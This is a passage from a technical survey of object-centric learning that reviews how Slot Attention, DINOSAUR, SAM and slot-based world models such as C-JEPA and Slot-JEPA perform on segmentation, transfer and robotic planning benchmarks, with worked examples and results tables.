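| Each object filled with its average colour | 39.2 | 7.2 |
| Outlines made convex | 19.1 | 2.6 |
| Objects given clearly different textures | 64.6 | 31.8 |
| Objects scaled to similar sizes | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| All four changes | 92.0 | 83.7 |

Different textures helped Slot Attention most, even though the objects were still patterned. On YCB, by contrast, IODINE scored higher with uniform colours (an AP of 76.8) than with different textures (32.4). Some of these scores varied a lot between runs, and one score of 31.8 had a standard deviation of 17.8 over three runs.

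Slot Attention segmented objects in COCO images poorly even when the background was easy to recognise. Yang and Yang gave the backgrounds a texture that contrasted with the objects. Slot Attention then found the background in 88% of images, up from 0.1%, but its AP for the objects was still only 2.1.

These results suggest that the models mainly group pixels by colour, which works on synthetic images because each object has its own colour. Photographs with all four changes contain plain, convex shapes of similar size, much like the synthetic scenes. The last row of the table therefore helps explain why the models fail, but not how to prevent it.

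### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) introduced DINOSAUR in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. The model keeps Slot Attention but changes the reconstruction target to features from DINO, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs without their labels. In the usual version, DINO divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and computes a feature vector for each patch. Slot Attention groups these vectors into slots, and a decoder predicts the vectors from the slots. DINO stays fixed while the rest of the model is trained.

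A small example shows why this changes the grouping. Suppose an image of a striped ball on a tiled floor has four patches, and each of two slots can store only one number:

| Patch | Brightness | Pretrained feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, black stripe | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Ball, white stripe | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Floor, dark tile | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Floor, light tile | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the slots must reconstruct brightness, grouping by brightness (one slot for the dark patches and one for the light patches) gives a total squared error of 0.01, while grouping by object (one slot for the ball and one for the floor) gives 0.82. If they must reconstruct the feature, grouping by object gives an error of 0.01 and grouping by brightness gives 0.50. The same training rule therefore favours grouping by brightness when the target is brightness and grouping by object when the target is the feature.

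Seitzer and colleagues found that the new target, rather than the better encoder, was crucial to the improvement. When they kept the pretrained encoder but had the model reconstruct pixels, the slots divided photographs into stripes. When they trained a convolutional encoder from scratch but had the model reconstruct DINO's features, FG-ARI on COCO was 40.9, about the same as the 40.5 with the pretrained encoder. Features from three other networks trained without labels also worked. Features from a network trained on ImageNet's class labels gave worse results, so learning object names does not seem to explain the improvement.

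Researchers disagree about whether DINOSAUR is unsupervised. Seitzer and colleagues call it fully unsupervised because nobody labelled its training images. Yang and Yang consider such methods "no longer purely unsupervised", because most ImageNet photographs show a single main object. The people who took and selected these photographs chose what to put in the frame, and a network could learn something about objects from those choices.

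### Scores on COCO and PASCAL VOC

Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, improved DINOSAUR by also training its encoder. Earlier attempts to do this had failed, because the encoder's features served as both the input and the target, so the model could make its task easier by changing the target. Didolkar and colleagues used a fixed copy of the encoder to supply the target. They also switched to a newer version of DINO and finished training on larger images. The scores of their model, FT-DINOSAUR, and several others on COCO were:

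| Method | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| SlotDiffusion | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| SPOT | 37.0 | 34.8 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 48.8 | 36.3 |

Two papers from early 2026 report further improvements on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often show one large object. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong et al., 2026) reports better results than earlier models with a fixed number of slots, but its evaluation leaves out FG-ARI. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler et al., 2026) reports a new state of the art on both data sets when its method is added to SPOT. The method applies Slot Attention to several layers of DINO instead of only the last, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and merges them.

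Even at the best mBO in the table, the closest mask for a typical object has an intersection over union of only about 0.36. The remaining difficulty is clearer in AP. On their version of COCO with real backgrounds, Yang and Yang measured an FG-ARI of 51.1 and an mBO of 27.0 for DINOSAUR, but an AP of only 1.7. The model often used its spare slots to split objects, and it broke the background into pieces. It also did poorly on synthetic objects against black backgrounds, which look very different from the photographs DINO was trained on.

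### Split objects, merged objects and the number of slots

If two people stand side by side, their patches have similar features, so one slot can describe both at little cost. Whether this happens depends partly on the decoder. Seitzer and colleagues compared a decoder that draws each slot separately with a transformer that rebuilds the patches one after another, using all the slots. They measured mBO once against masks of individual objects and once against masks that combine all objects of the same class. On COCO, the results were:

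| Decoder | FG-ARI | mBO, objects | mBO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each slot | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer decoder produced tighter masks but was more likely to put several people in one slot. On PASCAL VOC it reached an mBO of 44.0 for objects and 51.2 for classes. A program that counts or tracks individual people would probably do better with the first decoder, despite its lower mBO.

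Small objects cause a different kind of merging. On street scenes from the KITTI data set, DINOSAUR scored 70.3 on FG-ARI but only 19.4 on mBO. It found the large cars in the foreground but grouped many distant objects with the houses behind them. FG-ARI gives more weight to large objects because they have more pixels, while mBO counts every object equally.

The number of slots also affects what the model finds. With too few slots, DINOSAUR tends to group related objects, and with too many it tends to divide objects into parts, so no single number suits both images with one object and images with many. On COCO, 7 slots worked best for classes and 9 to 11 for individual objects. On MOVi-E, a synthetic data set with 11 to 23 realistic objects per scene, reducing the slots from 24 to 11 raised FG-ARI from 65.1 to 79.3 but lowered mBO from 35.5 to 32.7.

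Seitzer and colleagues chose the number of slots for photographs partly by how well the results scored against true masks. A user with unlabelled photographs would instead have to inspect the results and choose the most useful level of detail.

Ouyang and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the model many slots and selecting only some during training. They measure a slot's quality as the share of its attention that falls on patches where it beats all other slots. If a slot's attention adds up to 50 across the image, and 40 of that is on patches it wins, its quality is 0.8. The program adds slots in order of quality, skipping those that mostly repeat what others cover, until the selected slots cover 80% of the image. After training, all the slots compete, but some may win no patches. Earlier methods added a penalty for each slot in use, which conflicts with reducing the reconstruction error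 because more slots make reconstruction easier.

On COCO, QASA's individual-object mBO varies much less with the number of slots than DINOSAUR's or SPOT's does. But QASA still uses labels indirectly, because the researchers set the maximum number of slots to 33, one more than the largest number of labelled masks in an image. A concentrated slot can also cover only part of an object, so a slot that attends to just a dog's head could get a quality of 1.

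### Keeping track of objects in video

In video, a slot should also keep the same object from one frame to the next, which Slot Attention's random starting values do not ensure. A score computed separately for each frame would not detect two slots swapping objects, because the masks could be perfect in both frames.

Several methods extend slots to video, including SAVi++, STEVE, VideoSAUR and SlotContrast. Ouyang and colleagues note that VideoSAUR and SlotContrast add self-supervised training. Training on video does not by itself guarantee that a model separates objects well, as Seitzer and colleagues found on MOVi-C, a synthetic data set with 3 to 10 realistic objects per scene. STEVE had an FG-ARI of 44.3, hardly better than the 43.8 for dividing each frame into regular blocks. SAVi++ scored 10.4 when it learned to rebuild images and 30.0 when it learned to predict how each pixel moved.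 DINOSAUR, which learned from single frames, scored 68.6.

The comparison may be unfair to SAVi++, which normally receives the objects' positions in the first frame. Seitzer and colleagues left these out and suspect that the model needs different settings without them. They also restarted the slots for every frame, so their test measures how well the models separate objects but not whether they track them across frames.

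### Transfer to new kinds of images

A model that only works on images like its training data would be of limited use to a robot in a new building. Didolkar and colleagues trained models on COCO and tested them on 18,874 images from six other data sets, which ranged from synthetic scenes to detailed photographs. Models generally transferred well from photographs to synthetic images, but not from synthetic images to photographs. DINOSAUR transferred fairly well to crowded scenes even when trained on PASCAL VOC, which has few objects per image.

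The slots themselves also remained useful on new data sets. Didolkar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each object's category and position from DINOSAUR's slots. Probes using slots from the COCO model predicted category about as accurately as those using slots from models trained directly on each new data set, but their scores for position were 11% lower. As in Dittadi and colleagues' study, the probes needed labels.

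More data of the same kind helped little. DINOSAUR's scores on COCO levelled off after about 8,000 training images, and its average score on the other data sets levelled off after about 16,000. This suggests that the remaining errors come mainly from the features, the decoder or the fixed number of slots. The test is also weaker evidence about DINO than about the parts added to it, because Didolkar and colleagues did not check which objects were in DINO's own training data.

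### Segmentation models as rivals

Another approach replaces slots with a segmentation model that cuts each object out of the image and a second network that encodes each cutout separately. The number of objects can then vary, and the method can use the best available encoder without further training. It also removes misleading backgrounds. A classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may fail on a cow at the beach, but if it receives only the cow's pixels, the sand cannot influence it. On tests of this problem, encoding the cutouts gives significantly better classification than using slots.

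DINOSAUR's slots are more prone to such errors because DINO computes each patch's features from the whole image. The features of a patch on the cow can therefore contain information about the sand before Slot Attention groups the patches, and even a perfect mask would not remove that information.

Didolkar and colleagues compared slots with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a widely used segmentation model. With its largest network and the best threshold for each data set, SAM scored higher than FT-DINOSAUR on COCO in mBO (56.9 compared with 36.3) but lower in FG-ARI (44.9 compared with 48.8). With a smaller network and a fixed number of masks, SAM's mBO fell to 19.0 and its FG-ARI to 12.1. On average over the six other data sets, the best version of SAM was ahead by 30.7 points on mBO and 8.3 points on FG-ARI. Part of its advantage comes from its ability to output more masks, which helps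 it find small objects.

SAM learned from over a billion masks on 10 million images. Its success shows that a network can learn to separate unfamiliar objects after enough supervision, but not that it could discover them without any. FT-DINOSAUR is more relevant to the question of what unsupervised learning can achieve.

The distinction matters less to someone building a readable system. Masks do not name objects or describe their properties, and using an existing segmentation model requires no new labels. If the aim is only to get one vector per object, cutting objects out with such a model may be the better choice today. But the vector for each cutout can still mix colour, size and pose, as a slot can.

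### Grouping without slots

DINOSAUR's success raises the question of how much of the grouping is already present in the pretrained network. Seitzer and colleagues tested this by applying *k*-means directly to DINO's features, with no slots and no further training:

| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
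| *k*-means on DINO's features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

On MOVi-C, *k*-means produced masks that fitted the objects almost as well as DINOSAUR's, but it was much worse at separating different objects. On MOVi-E, where scenes are more crowded, the *k*-means masks fitted no better than regular blocks. The pretrained network therefore provides some of the grouping, and training the slots adds a good deal more.

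Didolkar and colleagues found what was missing by examining the main directions in which the features vary. In the newer version of DINO, one direction often marked the same kind of part in several objects, such as the heads of different people. After they trained the encoder together with the slots, the main directions separated one person from another and grouped each person's parts together. On COCO, *k*-means on the new features reached an FG-ARI of 34.0, up from 27.4.

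These tests may underestimate what a vision transformer represents. *k*-means only finds groups whose features are close together overall, but a network could use a few feature directions that have little effect on the total distance to encode which patches belong together. A probe trained on pairs of patches labeled by whether they show the same object could detect such a code, but the labels would then have specified which grouping to find.

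### Wheel, car or traffic

All these scores assume that each image has one correct division into objects. Suppose a photograph shows a car that covers 1,000 pixels, including two wheels of 100 pixels each. One model finds the whole car, and another finds the body and the two wheels separately. Their mBO depends on what the annotators outlined:

| Annotation | Model that finds the car | Model that finds the parts |
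|---|---|---|
| One car | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Body and two wheels | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Neither model is wrong about the image. A mechanic needs the wheels, a driver needs the car, and a city planner may need only the traffic. Joshi and colleagues' circuit raised the same difficulty, since the right variables depended on what the representation was for.

The pretrained network doesn't determine what counts as an object either, because its layers produce different groupings. In an example from Bock and colleagues, slots computed from DINO's tenth layer grouped a dog and a person together, while slots from later layers separated them. MUFASA merges the layers into a single set of slots, which improves scores on existing labels but discards the alternative groupings. A system that kept several levels, with wheels inside cars and cars inside traffic, would suit more purposes, but it would need a way to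 choose between the levels.

Motion can help determine what counts as an object without relying on an annotator. In *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) use a concept from cognitive science, the Spelke object, defined as physical stuff that moves together. Their network learns from motion which parts of a scene belong together, then applies this to still images. It clearly outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on difficult synthetic images and real images from robotics.

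This criterion would separate a car from the road, but it leaves some cases open. A wheel travels with the car and also turns on its axle, so it counts as part of the car if we consider the whole journey and as a separate object if we consider the rotation. A parked car does not move relative to the road, though a network that has learned from moving cars might still recognise it. A robot could get more evidence by pushing things, but whether it should treat a cup and its saucer as one object would still depend on whether it has to carry them to the table or wash them.

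## Object slots in world models used for planning

Besides telling a cup from its saucer, a robot has to predict how each will move when it pushes them. In a slot-based world model, an encoder turns each video frame into slots, and a predictor computes the next slots from the current ones and the robot's action. A search program uses these predictions to choose actions. Researchers can measure both how often the robot reaches its goal and how well the slots match the objects, but a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

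### From slots to actions

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, present a world model called C-JEPA. They tested it on PushT, a task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal image. Planning works as follows:

1. A fixed, pretrained encoder turns the recent frames and the goal image into four slots each.
2. The program draws many random sequences of actions.
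3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the slots one step at a time, using its own predictions as the input for the next step.
4. The program compares the final predicted slots with the goal slots.
5. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. The robot carries out the best sequence, and the program plans again from the new frame.

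The comparison in step 4 is a sum of squared distances:

cost = Σ ‖predicted slot − goal slot‖²

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) used 300 sequences and 30 rounds for the same task, so each plan required 9,000 imagined runs. These runs require much less computation when the input is small. C-JEPA's predictor receives six vectors of 128 numbers per frame: the four slots, the action and the robot's body position. DINO-WM, a world model that uses pretrained features without slots, receives 196 vectors of 384 numbers, one for each image patch. C-JEPA's input is about 1% as large, and C-JEPA took 673 seconds to plan and evaluate 50 attempts, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

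### Hiding objects during training

A predictor can often do well by extrapolating each object's past motion. To discourage this, C-JEPA hides some objects during training by replacing their slots with placeholders in every past frame except the first. The first frame stays visible because slots have no fixed order, so the predictor would otherwise have no way to identify the hidden object. Training penalises errors in the hidden past slots as well as the future ones. If the block is hidden, for example, the predictor has to infer its position from where it started and how the pusher moved.

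On PushT, Nam and colleagues compared models that all started from the same kind of pretrained features:

| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with patches | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM's predictor, with slots | 60.7% |
| C-JEPA's predictor, nothing hidden | 76.0% |
| C-JEPA's predictor, one slot hidden | 88.7% |

Replacing patches with slots therefore made planning much worse until the researchers also changed how the predictor learned.

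Masking also helped on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Hiding four of the seven slots during training raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four was worse than hiding none.

Despite the model's name, hiding a slot changes only what the predictor receives, and the object itself moves as before. Hiding slots therefore does not provide the kind of evidence from actions that BISCUIT's theorem uses to identify variables. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean that past states help predict future ones in a way that remains stable when slots are hidden, and they do not claim to identify true causes.

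### Slot quality and planning success

C-JEPA planned well on PushT even though its encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore tested whether slot quality matters for planning. They trained a better encoder, SlotContrast, and saved copies at different stages of training. They then trained a world model on each copy, using the same predictor design and planner each time.

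Planning success on PushT rose with slot quality, then levelled off once the slots were good. Its correlation was 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO, using versions of these scores that also measure whether a slot keeps the same object over time. Later checkpoints may also have learned more about the objects' positions, so the correlation does not prove that cleaner masks caused the improvement.

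On OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate levelled off early. The arm fills much more of the image than the cube, so a model can get high segmentation scores without representing the cube well. The task also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on PushT.

The researchers then varied two features of C-JEPA, masking and the input for body position. The success rates on PushT, in percent, were:

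| Encoder | Body position | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Well-bound slots reached 84.7% without body position or masking. Poorly bound slots reached 74.7% without them and 85.3% with both. With 50 goals and three random seeds, the difference between 84.7% and 85.3% is a single attempt. The 10-point gap between the encoders may not be due to the slots alone, since SlotContrast also used a newer version of DINO.

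Masking without the robot's body position made both encoders worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that masking makes the predictor rely more on body position than on interactions between objects. This would weaken Nam and colleagues' explanation for PushT, but reliance on body position cannot explain the improvement on CLEVRER, where there is no robot.

### Why a planner can use unreadable slots

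An agent can plan well even when its slots do not match whole objects. VideoSAUR divided the PushT scene into irregular regions, with parts of the same object in different slots. No single slot held the block, yet the agent reached its goal as often as with clean slots.

When a planner minimizes squared distance to a goal, this objective doesn't favor storing each object's position in a separate variable, because rotating the variables leaves the distance unchanged. Suppose a ball is at position 2 and a box at 6, and the goal is to have them at 3 and 6. With separate variables, the squared distance is 1² + 0² = 1. An entangled model might store the sum and difference of the positions, each divided by √2. Before this division, the sum has to change from 8 to 9 and the difference from 4 to 3, so the squared distance is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. One version may still be easier for a predictor to learn.

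Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, found another case where planning did not depend much on clean masks. Their model learns its slots and its predictor together from raw images, without a pretrained network. It averaged 92.9% success over four tasks, compared with 84.8% for DINO-WM. When they removed a part of the training objective that encourages each slot to cover the same kind of content in every image, the masks overlapped more, but success on PushT fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. They trained each version once, so this drop could be due to chance.

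Even a clean mask can be misleading about what its slot contains. Donninelli and Panizon trained linear probes to predict the positions of the pusher and the block, and the block's angle, from single slots. In one model, the correlations between predicted and true values were:

| What the mask covers | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.40 | under 0.01% |
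| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Part of the block | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 4% |
| Block | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 61% |

The pusher's slot also contains a good deal of information about the block. This may be partly because the pusher is usually near the block, but Brady and colleagues found similar traces of other objects in slots trained on sprites. A probe can also predict the block's position fairly well from the background slot, although that slot's values hardly change from one image to the next. Such small changes contribute almost nothing to the planning cost. A successful probe therefore shows that a slot contains information, but not that the planner uses it.

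### New colours and new shapes

In tests by Nazirjonov and colleagues, pretrained features seemed to contribute more to robustness than object slots did, although researchers often expect slots to help a model cope with unfamiliar scenes. The researchers changed one property of the scene at a time and compared a slot model and DINO-WM, which both use pretrained features, with LeWorldModel, which learns a single vector for the whole image from scratch. When they recoloured objects in PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell only moderately, and LeWorldModel failed badly. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust to every change.

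Every model failed when the researchers changed an object's shape. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one when the pusher hits it, and giving the block its own slot does not enable the model to predict how the new shape will move.

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in a similar test. The model succeeded in 92% of attempts with the familiar T-shaped block and 58% with new shapes, compared with 74% and 28% for DINO-WM. Slot-JEPA also looks up similar earlier movements from the same environment when predicting, which may have helped as much as the slots.

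Disentangling the latent variables has had similarly mixed results. *CausalDreamer* (2026) reports that a world model trained to do this scored an average of 0.307 on six altered tasks, compared with 0.246 for a pretrained baseline. The disentangled model did better with distracting backgrounds but worse in mazes with a new layout. In entirely new environments, neither model's plans did meaningfully better than random actions.

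### Dividing a slot into properties

Even if a slot describes only the block, its numbers may mix the block's colour, shape and position. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, address this by dividing each slot into 8 or 16 blocks of numbers, each meant to hold one property. Their model, SysBinder, adds two steps to every round of Slot Attention:

1. It splits the information that a slot has gathered from the image into equal parts and updates each block from its own part, with a separate small network.
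2. It replaces each block with a weighted average of 64 learned vectors, called prototypes. Every block position has its own prototypes, which all the slots share.

The second step limits what a block can express. When the researchers removed it, the model separated the objects just as well, but the properties became much more mixed. Replacing the transformer decoder with the one from Slot Attention also made the properties much more mixed.

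Singh and colleagues tested SysBinder on three synthetic data sets based on CLEVR. The easiest varied only colour, shape and position, the second added size and material and used 137 colours, and the third had textured objects and backgrounds. On the first two, the DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness were nearly twice those of earlier slot models. On the easiest set, different blocks specialised in shape, colour and position. Swapping one block between two objects could exchange only the property it encoded, for example turning a red ball and a blue box into a blue ball and a red box. The researchers describe the absolute performance as "far from perfect" and leave more complex natural scenes to future work.

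*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) makes the blocks easier to read by grouping similar values of each block and storing only the number of the group. An object's description shrinks from 2,048 numbers to at most 16. To test how much information remained, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each object's properties from its description. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Data | Labelled examples | SysBinder | Neural Concept Binder |
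|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 2,000 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| CLEVR-Easy | 20 | 64.9 | 94.2 |
| CLEVR | 2,000 | 98.9 | 97.3 |
| CLEVR | 20 | 79.1 | 88.6 |

Grouping lost little information and made the properties much easier to learn from a few labels. But the classifiers could use all of an object's blocks at once, so these accuracies do not show that each block matches one property.

People who examined example images from each group found that some groups had a clear meaning, such as "large" or "cube". Other groups mixed colours, with one containing both red and grey objects and another containing blue, green and purple ones. Several blocks also had their own group for grey, so no single number represented that colour.

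*Learning Disentangled Representation in Object-Centric Models for Visual Dynamics Prediction via Transformers* (2024) presents a model that divides each object's description into such blocks to predict how a scene will change.

### Reading and editing the variables

A stronger test of readability is to change a variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Neural Concept Binder* includes such a test with an image classifier. The colour grey happened to correlate with one class in the training images, so the classifier learned to rely on it. Setting the groups for grey to zero made the classifier more accurate on images without this correlation, and worked better than retraining it with feedback on its explanations.

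The researchers used the groups to solve Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replaced the digits. Simulated human feedback about which groups to merge or delete substantially improved the results. Feedback from GPT-4 improved them when there were few example pictures per digit, but made them worse when there were more, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently.

More recent experiments have tested other kinds of model:

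- *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a world model with variables for named concepts. When the researcher set "Moka Pot" to zero and "Pan" to one, the moka pots faded from the predicted image and a pan appeared.
- *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) concerns a network with 192 internal variables that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. Changing its state along just four directions could put it on a chosen alternative course, which the network then continued by itself. The directions apply only to that particular trained network, and need not match properties that people have names for.
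- In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), researchers replaced one object in a two-object scene by adding and subtracting vectors. In most settings, the edited vector matched the intended scene, although the models have no slots.

These results show that researchers can edit a model's internal state without slots or disentangled variables. Slots could provide an obvious place to make the edit, but someone first has to find the right slot. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) automates this search with linear probes that predict an agent's actions from each slot, though the probes need examples labelled with those actions. The probe results agreed with manual inspection about which slots mattered, and the probes' scores correlated strongly with how well an agent could learn to imitate behaviour from those slots. Only one or two slots contained information useful for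 imitation.

None of these experiments edited an unsupervised slot in a planning agent to see whether its actions changed as predicted. In PushT, a researcher could do a simple version of this by putting the block's slot from a different image into the goal and checking whether the agent pushes the block to the new place. In Donninelli and Panizon's model, the pusher's slot would still contain traces of the old block position, so the edited goal would be slightly contradictory.

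### What large world models use

Large video models used for planning mostly work with features that aren't grouped into objects. V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, which learn from video by predicting features instead of pixels, represent each frame as a grid of patches. Researchers have trained a version of V-JEPA 2 to predict the patch features that result from a robot's actions.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, gives two disadvantages of slots. The first is that the number of pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects. This is a weak argument for using patches instead, because they have the same problem on a larger scale. Seven slots form 21 pairs, while 196 patches form 19,110. The second, more serious disadvantage is that slots assume a scene divides cleanly into objects, but water, smoke and piles of laundry are hard to divide this way.

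*SlotMemory* (2026), a system for generating long videos, uses slots only to find relevant stored information. It keeps the information itself in the generator's original format, because storing it in the slots would compress a detailed scene into a small number of variables.

Slot-JEPA offers some evidence of what adding slots to a large model can achieve. Wen and colleagues trained a module that divides V-JEPA 2.1's patch features into slots, each with a mask for every frame. For planning, the contents of the slots stay fixed and the model predicts how the masks will move. Progress can then be measured by the squared distance a mask still has to travel, which is a better measure than patch-by-patch error. Suppose a block covers patch 3 in a row and should move to patch 10. Moving it to patch 5 does not reduce the patch-by-patch error, because the block and its target still do not overlap,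 but it reduces the squared distance from 49 to 25.

Slot-JEPA succeeded on 86.1% of 108 robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, even though only V-JEPA 2.1 received the target's true position while the arm was far away. Part of the gain came from Slot-JEPA's memory of earlier movements, since V-JEPA 2.1 reached 58.3% when given that memory. Wen and colleagues warn that a slot may merge several objects or cover only part of one.

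In *Programmable World Model* (2026), by contrast, the designers choose the readable variables. Each object has a three-dimensional box with a position, size, orientation and identity, along with other relevant states. A pretrained video model fills in everything else, because such models are already good at rendering texture, lighting and fine movement. The readable part is therefore deliberately coarse. It could show a robot arm's position and orientation, but would leave the bend of the elbow to the video model.
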